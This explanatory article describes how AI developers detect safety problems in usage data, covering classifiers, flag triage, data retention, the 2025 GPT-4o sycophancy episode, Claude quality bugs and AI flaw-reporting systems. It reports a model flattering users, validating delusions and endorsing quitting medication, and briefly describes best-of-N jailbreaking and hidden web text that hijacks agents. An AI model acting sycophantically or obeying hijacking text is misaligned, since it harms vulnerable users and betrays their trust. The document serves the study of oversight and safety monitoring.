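# How AI developers draw safety information from the conversations of millions of users

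## How conversations become safety information

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, usually keep records of how people use their services. These records cover millions of people and include conversations, users' ratings and complaints, account activity, and tool calls, in which a model runs a search, opens a file or executes code for a user. Together they make up a service's usage data. Developers use this data to run their products, train new models and learn about safety. It helps with safety because it contains evidence of how models behave with real people, outside any test the developer designed.

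Developers argue that they need this evidence. After more than six months of safety work on the model GPT-4, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse the technology. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced a tool for finding patterns across many conversations. Anthropic argued there that evaluations (prepared tests of a model) and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) work only if the tester knows beforehand what to look for.

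OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the stronger claim that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." Under its practice of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a system, studies what happens, and applies the lessons to the next one. The company says this assumes that AI improves in steps small enough for today's system to be a guide to tomorrow's. It also cautions that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

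The claim suits companies that want to release products, which does not make it false, but it treats records as if they were information. Releasing a product only produces records. Someone still has to pick a record out from millions of others, work out what it means and act on it before it becomes information. The goal is to find a safety signal, which is a pattern in usage data that is evidence of harm, misuse or unwanted model behavior, and that someone could act on.

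### What developers look for

The most familiar problem developers look for is misuse by users, such as a fraudster asking for a hundred versions of an email that imitates a bank. They also look for misbehavior by the model, which can occur when the user has done nothing wrong. For example, a programmer might ask a coding assistant to repair one file, and it deletes another. A third concern is harm that nobody intended. A lonely person might talk to a chatbot for five hours a day and gradually stop seeing friends, even though they break no rule and the chatbot's answers are courteous.

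*How we think about safety and alignment*, from OpenAI, divides AI failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Unintended harm to a single user doesn't fit neatly into one category. Some of it falls under misalignment, which for OpenAI includes a model influencing people to do things they otherwise would not, and some looks more like societal disruption on a small scale.

The distinction affects who is likely to notice a problem. A fraudster has good reason to hide it, and the programmer with the missing file will probably complain, but the lonely user may be the most satisfied of the three and see nothing to report.

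### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he feels fine and wants to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot congratulates him on taking charge of his health and writes him a plan for stopping. He thanks it and closes the app. The chatbot's reply is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests.

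The service first has to log the exchange. The log contains what he and the model wrote, but not whether he stopped the tablets or fell ill. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays on the account until the user deletes it. The company then erases it within 30 days, unless it has already cut the chat's link to the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. If the man deletes the chat and has a stroke two months later, the company may no longer have a record to examine.

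Detection comes next. Explicit feedback is what users deliberately tell the developer, such as a thumbs-down or a report. The man liked the answer, so if he rates it at all, he will rate it well. Implicit feedback is what users reveal without meaning to report it, such as by rephrasing the same request three times, growing upset, or coming back every day. If he returned a week later to ask why he felt dizzy, that would be implicit feedback, provided someone connected the two conversations.

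The other route is automatic and can use a classifier, a system that scores a message or conversation for a given kind of content, such as how likely it is to concern suicide. A score above some threshold produces a flag, a mark that the conversation or account may need review. A user's report is also a flag. The methods in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* include classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. Blocklists and hash-matching find only what someone has already listed. A suicide classifier would probably give a cheerful exchange about tablets a low score.

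Aggregate analysis might do better. It reports patterns across many conversations and withholds the individual ones, so an analyst could see a growing group of chats about quitting medication without reading this man's. Anthropic's Clio works this way. But to protect privacy, Clio also hides topics with too few users or conversations, so a harm that has happened to only a few people can be missed.

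If the conversation is flagged, an employee or an AI judge reads it. An AI judge is a language model instructed to read conversations and assess what happened in them. For this conversation, it might be asked, "Did the assistant encourage the user to ignore medical advice?" The company then triages the flags, sorting them by seriousness and deciding whether to dismiss each one, investigate it, punish the user or pass the case on. A threat against a named school takes priority over an insult, and may lead to a referral, in which the company gives information about the user to the police or another outside authority.

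Even with a careful reviewer, the tablet conversation could easily get no further than this point. The enforcement actions that OpenAI lists under content moderation include warnings, account restrictions and limits on sharing, all responses to content that breaks its rules. The man broke no rules, so a reviewer who asks whether he violated a policy will correctly answer no and close the case. The people who train the model won't learn of its fault unless the reviewer has a separate way to report it to them.

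Diagnosis means finding out why the model answered as it did. The cause could be a recent update, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, a memory of earlier chats, or chance, because a model may give different answers to the same question. A developer that repeats the request may get a sensible reply and conclude that nothing is wrong. To tell whether the behavior was an accident or recurs, the developer needs its prevalence, the share of all messages, conversations or users in which it occurs. The figure depends heavily on which of the three is counted. If 1,000 users each hold ten conversations of 20 messages, and 50 of those users each receive one sycophantic medical answer, the prevalence is 5% of users, 0.5% of conversations and 0.025% of messages.

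When a developer finds a fault in the model, it may retrain the model or rewrite its instructions. When it finds misuse, it may close the account. A clumsy fix causes harm too. For example, a model that refuses to discuss medication fails everyone with an ordinary question about side effects. Enforcement also goes wrong. OpenAI lets users appeal and reverses the action when an appeal succeeds. Appeals therefore expose some false accusations, but they don't reveal misuse the company missed, because nobody appeals those cases.

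Finally, developers check that the fix worked. This check can mislead them if they use the same classifier that missed the original conversation, because it will detect no problem either before or after the fix. Checking for rare faults also requires a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a fault now occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, a developer must examine about 300,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no cases.

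### Whose conversations a developer can see

All this depends on the developer being allowed to read the conversations. For consumer accounts it generally is, even when the user has opted out of training. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, personal plans share conversations for training by default, but users can turn this off. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI's consumer terms of late 2026 let authorized staff and contractors read content to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer support requests and handle legal matters. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history and aren't used for training, but the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If a user who has opted out rates a response, the whole conversation may be used for training.

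Anthropic's consumer terms work similarly. Its August 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* extended chat retention to five years for users who allow training and kept the 30-day period for those who don't. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) notes that Anthropic may still process flagged or user-reported content after a user opts out. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps flagged conversations for up to two years, feedback for five years, and the scores assigned by its automatic safety systems for up to seven years. Anthropic can therefore hold a score for five years after deleting the conversation that would show whether the score was right.

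So an opt-out on either service does little to hinder the developer's investigation of a particular case. It mainly hinders slower work, such as training better classifiers, which Anthropic gave as one reason for requesting the data, or comparing this year's conversations with those of three years ago.

Business customers can withhold much more of their data. Many use the models through an API, an interface that lets them build their own software on a model. Under its terms as of November 2026, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default to monitor abuse, but approved customers can keep their content out of those logs. This is called zero data retention. Automated systems still check each request as it passes through. OpenAI also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, regardless of the customer's agreement, and it reserves the right to withdraw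 zero data retention from a particular customer on particular models to investigate severe risks.

Checking requests one at a time can miss attacks spread across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, each of which may look unremarkable alone, in the hope that one gets through. For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention in June 2026 for business customers who wanted its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Many firms in regulated industries found that hard to accept, and OpenAI saw a chance to win their business. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two policies in August.

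That month, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's own machines or is encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but never the text. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design, in which the logs can stay in the customer's cloud storage and flags go directly to the customer's reviewers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* records that the default retention period for these models was still 30 days in November, though eligible customers could have zero retention for a limited time while the new system was being introduced.

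These designs keep detection possible but leave much of the follow-up to the customer. A bank's security team has good reason to pursue a stolen password but less reason to tell Anthropic that the model flattered an employee into a bad decision. OpenAI's staff see only a category and a severity, so they cannot tell a false alarm from a real case unless the customer chooses to share more.

Developers learn even less about how people use open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, its numerical parameters, and run it on their own computer, so the developer has no logs to read and no account to close. OpenAI's advice on sharing weights is therefore about what to consider beforehand, including how a malicious party could modify the model. These gaps make a developer's usage data an unrepresentative sample of how people use its models, and it probably includes the least from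 the hospitals, banks and law firms that guard their records most closely.

### What a flag costs

Two measures describe how well a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases, and recall is the share of real cases that get flagged. If 80 conversations involve fraud and a classifier flags 50 conversations, 40 of which involve fraud, its precision is 80% (40 of 50) and its recall is 50% (40 of 80).

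Anthropic found both kinds of error when it compared Clio's results with those of its existing classifiers. The classifiers sometimes missed prohibited content when the user had asked Claude to translate it, which lowers recall. They also wrongly flagged programming questions about security, Dungeons & Dragons players' combat statistics, and job seekers' résumés, because the résumés contain personal information. These false positives lower precision, and they are a bigger problem when real cases are rare.

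An illustrative calculation shows how expensive; the figures are assumptions and describe no actual company. A service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 is a real case of some serious harm, which makes 100 cases. The classifier's recall is 90%, so it flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, a rate that sounds excellent and yields about 10,000 false alarms. With *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the rate of false alarms among harmless conversations,

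precision = *pr* / (*pr* + *f*(1 − *p*)) = 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%.

If each flag takes five minutes to review, the day's queue takes about 841 hours, or the work of 140 reviewers who each read for six hours. To cover all seven days of the week with ordinary days off, the company needs nearly 200 reviewers. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative assumption | Flags a day | Real cases among them | Precision | Review hours | Reviewers |
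|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% | 841 | 140 |
| Harm ten times rarer | 10,009 | 9 | 0.09% | 834 | 139 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.01% | 1,090 | 90 | 8.3% | 91 | 15 |
| An AI judge screens the flags first | 586 | 86 | 15% | 49 | 8 |

Reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations, so when the harm becomes ten times rarer, the company needs only one fewer reviewer. A better classifier or an AI judge saves far more labor. In the last row, the judge correctly clears 95% of the false alarms, which cuts the staff from 140 to eight. It also wrongly clears 5% of the real cases, or four or five a day, on top of the ten that the classifier had already missed. The five minutes cover only the decision about the flag. Diagnosis and repair take longer and need different people.

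Those ten missed cases are not in the queue, and finding them by reading conversations at random is impractical. Only about one in every million of the almost 10 million unflagged conversations is a missed case, and reading a million conversations at five minutes each would take some 83,000 hours. A developer that wants to know what its classifiers miss needs another method, and the oldest is to let users complain.

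## User ratings and user reports: faulty updates to ChatGPT and Claude in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic put rating buttons next to ChatGPT's and Claude's answers, and both companies also accept written complaints. A rating takes a second, so developers can collect a great many, while a complaint takes more effort and may explain what went wrong. In 2025 both companies released changes that made their models worse. OpenAI's ratings indicated that users liked the faulty model. Anthropic's users correctly complained that Claude had gotten worse, but its engineers needed weeks to work out what the complaints were about.

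### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The April 2025 update made the model markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's full account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

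OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users started complaining right away. In a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that one of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night staff changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), which they could do quickly. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

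The fault came partly from how OpenAI had used its user ratings. To turn a model that predicts text into an assistant, the company first trains it on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind that scored well. The score is a weighted combination of several reward signals, such as whether the response is correct, safe, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

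A thumbs-up can't directly score a new response, because no user has seen that response yet. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict whether a user would press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, one of which somebody preferred. Training one on ratings of single responses is unusual but workable.

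Adding a signal can change what the model learns even if the other signals stay exactly as they were. Suppose the score is a weighted average of a primary signal *P*, which penalizes flattery, and a predicted rating *T*, where *w* is the weight of the rating:

score = (1 − *w*)*P* + *wT*.

In an invented example, an honest reply has *P* = 0.8 and *T* = 0.5, and a flattering one has *P* = 0.6 and *T* = 0.9. If the rating has a weight of 0.1, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Training rewards the flattering reply over the honest one once the weight exceeds one third, even though the primary signal still favors the honest reply by the same margin.

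OpenAI believes something like this happened, though it hasn't published the weights or said exactly what the primary signal was. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory of earlier chats made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert puts more of the blame on the ratings. He thinks reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize for the easiest one, and that predicted thumbs-ups were probably too easy.

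### Why ratings favor flattery

ChatGPT users rate the answers to their own questions. John Schulman, a researcher whom Lambert quotes, thinks this probably causes sycophancy, and that developers have not studied enough whether someone else should do the rating. A doctor would have rated the chatbot's plan for stopping blood-pressure tablets less favourably than the man who asked for it.

Two papers on other chatbots describe the effects of training on user approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports training a model on the "Love" reactions users gave a chatbot's messages. Many of those messages were affectionate goodbyes, and the model learned to say goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of responses before this training, in 2.0% after training with a moderate weight on the reactions, and in 2.8% with an aggressive weight. At the aggressive setting,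 the model sometimes repeated the word many times in a response, which lowering the weight prevented.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar trouble. Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. They often didn't press it when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, so a reward model that predicted thumbs-ups scored long answers above useful questions. The ratio of good to bad ratings also differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so this reward model could predict ratings by recognizing the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. Its predictions still broadly agreed with those of the developers' ordinary preference model. The developers therefore kept the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses, but stopped using them as a direct target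 for reinforcement learning.

That seems a sensible compromise, because ratings contain real information about quality, but training heavily on them also brings out whatever else they contain. An engineer can find out whether a chatbot says "bye" too often by counting the word. No single word indicates sycophancy, so a developer needs a specific test to measure it.

### How the update passed its checks

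OpenAI did not have that test in its release process. It ran a broad set of automatic evaluations, safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares what they do. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between responses shown side by side, and patterns of usage.

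OpenAI trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, then used thumbs-up counts to help decide whether to release it. An A/B test of this kind can show that users dislike a model, but not that it pleases them too much, and a larger test would only have measured their approval more precisely. None of the automatic evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

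Some of the expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off." OpenAI gave more weight to its good numbers than to their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. Lambert is sympathetic, and points out that odd behavior is common in new models, that testers find it hard to pin down, and that a release decision may involve hundreds of measurements. A company that stopped for every uneasy tester would release very little. But the testers' opinion deserved more weight than its small share of the evidence suggests, because they were judging the model against the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, while the A/B results all depended on whether users liked the model.

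The *New York Times* account, which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, is less flattering to the company. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the update, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had mentioned only "usage patterns." By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

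The two accounts also differ on how much staff knew. According to the *Times*, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and gave too much praise, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for a while. Both accounts can be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test reports, in which case "slightly off" understates what the specialists thought.

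Lambert rejects the theory, popular among some of his colleagues, that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. People who train model behavior at several laboratories had told him that they weren't thinking about user retention at all. That is compatible with what the *Times* found, because retention can still influence the model if the people who pick the winning version can see which one brings users back.

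The rollback was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version with more balanced behavior. That version was GG, released in late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to the *Times*, OpenAI made GG the default again because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. In the months that followed, some people in mental health crises talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day.

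The problem may have begun before March. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* article that ziyunli quotes on a personal website, reports that people involved in the training described an approach called LUPO, or "local user preference optimization." ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Early versions that had learned heavily from these choices barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users loved the model. Engineers kept using the same signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. If this account is right, the thumbs data of April 2025 reinforced the model's existing tendency to please users.

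### What OpenAI promised afterwards

OpenAI made its first promises on April 29, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and added to them on May 2. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavior problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and A/B results looked good. It might let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase. It would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. It would also give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and let users choose among several default personalities.

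By late 2025 ChatGPT customers did have a choice of personalities, such as "candid," "quirky" or "friendly," and Fortune (2026) describes controls for warmth and enthusiasm in the newer models. The default model also changed in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. A Stanford psychiatrist who had compared the two models told them that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health issues.

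It is much harder for outsiders to check OpenAI's promise to block a launch because of a model's behavior, because the company could hold back an overly agreeable update without telling the public.

OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and wrote to all staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman's "code red" memo asked for "better use of user signals." Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* quotes the phrase from the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting and interprets it as a renewed focus on engagement, though it could also mean better safeguards on those signals.

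Measuring long-term satisfaction would not obviously solve the problem either. It would reveal when an answer pleases a user today but disappoints them next week, but it would miss dependence on a chatbot that the user continues to enjoy. When OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o in early 2026, a small group of its most loyal and satisfied users begged Altman to keep it. OpenAI said it had considered users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

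### Three bugs in Claude

From early August 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse at its work, and many suspected that Anthropic was saving money on computing power. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, and traces the complaints to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model. The bugs affected quality, and nobody has described them as a danger to users, but the case is relevant here because of how Anthropic handled the reports.

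First, a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. Then a faulty configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some outputs. A Thai or Chinese word might appear in an English answer, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The remaining bug affected how Claude picks its words. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the system chooses among the most likely ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work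 on one attempt and fail on the next.

| Bug | Began | Known reach | Anthropic's fix | Days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first; 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 | September 4 | 30 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; no percentage published | September 2 | 8 |
| Faulty token choice | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some of Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no percentage published | September 4 for Haiku 3.5; September 12 for Opus 3 | 9–10; 17–18 |

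The September 4 fix for the routing error took up to two more weeks to reach every platform. The bug affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because a user whose request reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it for follow-up questions. The bug rarely affected customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google. The share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

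A simple calculation shows why the early complaints didn't stand out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users complain about 1% of sound answers and 5% of faulty ones. When 0.8% of answers are faulty, the overall complaint rate rises from 1% to 1.03%, a change that an ordinary busy week could easily produce. When 16% are faulty, the rate reaches 1.64%, which is hard to miss. Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. By September 12 it had identified the causes and put fixes in place, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and it closed the incident on September 17.

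Engineers could find such a fault earlier by sorting the complaints by server. With the same invented figures, they would see a complaint rate of 5% on the wrong servers and 1% on the right ones, even in the first week. Anthropic admits that it lacked "a clear way to connect" the complaints to its recent changes. Reports jumped on August 29, when a routine adjustment of server traffic began sending many more requests to the wrong servers, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two. The reports looked random because three bugs were producing different symptoms on different platforms.

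Anthropic's own tests missed the bugs too. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a model that made occasional mistakes could still score well. Anthropic's privacy rules also made it harder to investigate by reading the conversations that had gone wrong, because they limit how and when engineers can see what users write, especially if the user has not submitted the conversation as feedback. Reports sent with the thumbs-down button in the app or the `/bug` command in Claude Code were more helpful than complaints on social media, which gave engineers a reason to investigate but not the conversation itself.

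Relaxing those rules would have made debugging easier but weakened protection for every user who has told Claude something private. Anthropic instead promised tools that would let engineers work on reported problems without reducing privacy, and more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on the live service.

### The same problem in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another decline in quality. Nolan (2026) reported users' complaints on April 14 in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, and later that month the company published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems." This time the faults were in the software around the model.

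On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did in Claude Code to shorten long waits. It reversed the change on April 7 after users objected. A bug introduced on March 26 made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, a new instruction to write briefly made Claude worse at programming. Engineers withdrew the instruction on April 20, after broader tests than they had run before release showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

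Once again the early reports were hard to tell from normal variation, and neither internal testing nor staff's own use reproduced the faults at first, partly because not all staff were using the public version of Claude Code. An unrelated internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning helped hide the memory bug, which took more than a week to diagnose. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the problems because of people who sent reports through the `/feedback` command or posted examples that others could reproduce.

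The reasoning setting also shows how implicit feedback can mislead. While users were complaining that Claude seemed less intelligent, Anthropic made the setting more visible so that they could raise it themselves, but most left it unchanged. An analyst with only the usage logs might have concluded that these users were content with the lower setting. They may instead not have known what it did, or not have bothered to raise it, since people seldom change a default.

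OpenAI withdrew its update within days, while Anthropic took weeks to fix its 2025 bugs. OpenAI's fault was easier to identify from user reports because OpenAI had given everyone the same new model at the same time, and anyone could show the fault in a screenshot. Claude's users were describing several problems at once, while others saw nothing wrong. The difference in speed therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI was better at handling reports.

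Ratings are still useful. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Anthropic asks users for that signal. A thumbs-down is fairly good evidence of a fault, but a thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that there is none, because the user may not know enough to recognize one. Developers run into trouble when they treat the two as opposite ends of one scale and train a model to score higher on it.

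### Reporting a safety fault

Suppose the daughter of the man who stopped taking his tablets finds his conversation and wants to tell the developer. She can press thumbs-down from his account, but to explain that the answer was dangerous, she has to find the right form, which even AI researchers struggle to do. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public incident databases. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one applied to a given flaw.

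The daughter's complaint would fit OpenAI's "Report Content" form, which takes safety incidents, but not the Anthropic and Google forms in the survey, which are for vulnerabilities. These are weaknesses that could lead to an incident, and security specialists usually look for them. Only three of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous. There is little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when a competitor's model could well have the same flaw, so a careful reporter has to fill in a separate form for each company.

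The forms also vary greatly in length and content. The one from MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, has 53 fields, while OpenAI's vulnerability form on the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd has seven. Shorter forms bring in more reports, but less useful ones. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it and the person's location. Most forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box. Knowing how people had reached Claude would have helped Anthropic a good deal in August 2025, because the routing error was far more common on its own service than on Amazon's or Google's.

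Some evidence is legally risky to submit. Sexual images of children are illegal to possess in many circumstances, even for someone trying to report that a model produced them. Few of the reporting forms give guidance about this.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) had proposed a remedy, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarized on April 28, the day OpenAI began its rollback. The plan borrows from computer security, where companies have long accepted reports from outsiders and often pay for them. It includes a standard report template and a legal "safe harbor" that would protect people who test models in good faith from lawsuits and account bans. It also includes a disclosure coordination center that would pass each flaw to every affected developer and publish what the developers did about it. Longpre said that people who report flaws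 now either email the company and hear nothing more, or shame it on social media. Public shaming worked quickly in the GPT-4o episode, partly because the flaw was funny.

FLARE-AI is a working version of the template and part of the clearinghouse. A reporter first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the reporter gets advice about the proper authorities, and the form does not accept the material. Otherwise the reporter fills in between six and 30 fields, and the system produces a file that other organizations' software can read. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released FLARE-AI in July, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations. Security researchers tested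 early versions by filing flaws they had already found, and their comments improved the form. It is still unknown whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and its developers list both as questions for future research. The legal protection was also still missing. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

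The companies have extended their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as ordinary security holes. It covers cases such as a web page with hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks in general, but OpenAI runs a separate program for one dangerous kind. From April to June, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five forbidden questions about biology. In July OpenAI (2026) made this a permanent private program and doubled the reward. It is unclear from this change whether anyone had won the original sum.

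Published results are scarce. Infosecurity Magazine reports 409 rewarded vulnerabilities, but these come from OpenAI's older security bounty, which began in April 2023. They are evidence that outsiders will find and report software faults if a company pays them, though they provide little evidence about faults in how a model treats people.

OpenAI's safety bounty probably would not have paid anyone for reporting GPT-4o's sycophancy. Outside the bounty's listed categories, OpenAI considers flaws that lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps." An attack that steals a password would qualify, but no single step would fix a tendency to agree too readily across millions of conversations, and one flattering reply looks harmless. The heaviest users were best placed to report the sycophancy, but some of them liked it too much to complain.

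## ChatGPT users in crisis: from unsearched conversations to measured rates

In March 2025, a month before the sycophantic April update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders began to get strange emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. These people felt that it understood them better than any human had, and that it was revealing secrets of the universe to them. Altman passed the emails to several deputies to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails were how the new behavior got "on our radar."

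The people who sent these emails were thrilled, so anyone tallying the emails as feedback would have counted them as praise. Someone had to read them to see a reason to worry about the senders.

OpenAI's records contained other conversations like these. The *New York Times* eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The chatbot told a young mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that his new mathematical formula could bring down the internet, and that he should alert national security agencies. But OpenAI's investigations team was looking for offenses, namely fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. According to the *Times*, the company was not yet searching conversations for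 signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it didn't see how many such conversations there were.

OpenAI had earlier reasons to look. In 2020 it supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, some staff argued that the arrangement with Replika was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. Krueger told the *Times* that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

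Her remark weakens OpenAI's case for learning through release, at least for this kind of harm. The company needed hundreds of millions of users, and a search of their conversations, to find out how often a chatbot hurt vulnerable people, but it could have learned without them that such harm was possible.

OpenAI began the search in 2025, after its embarrassing April update and more reports of troubling conversations. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues what his team was doing for vulnerable users. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and that parents would get new controls. By November, the *Times* reported, OpenAI was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents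 could get an alert if their child wrote about plans to harm themselves.

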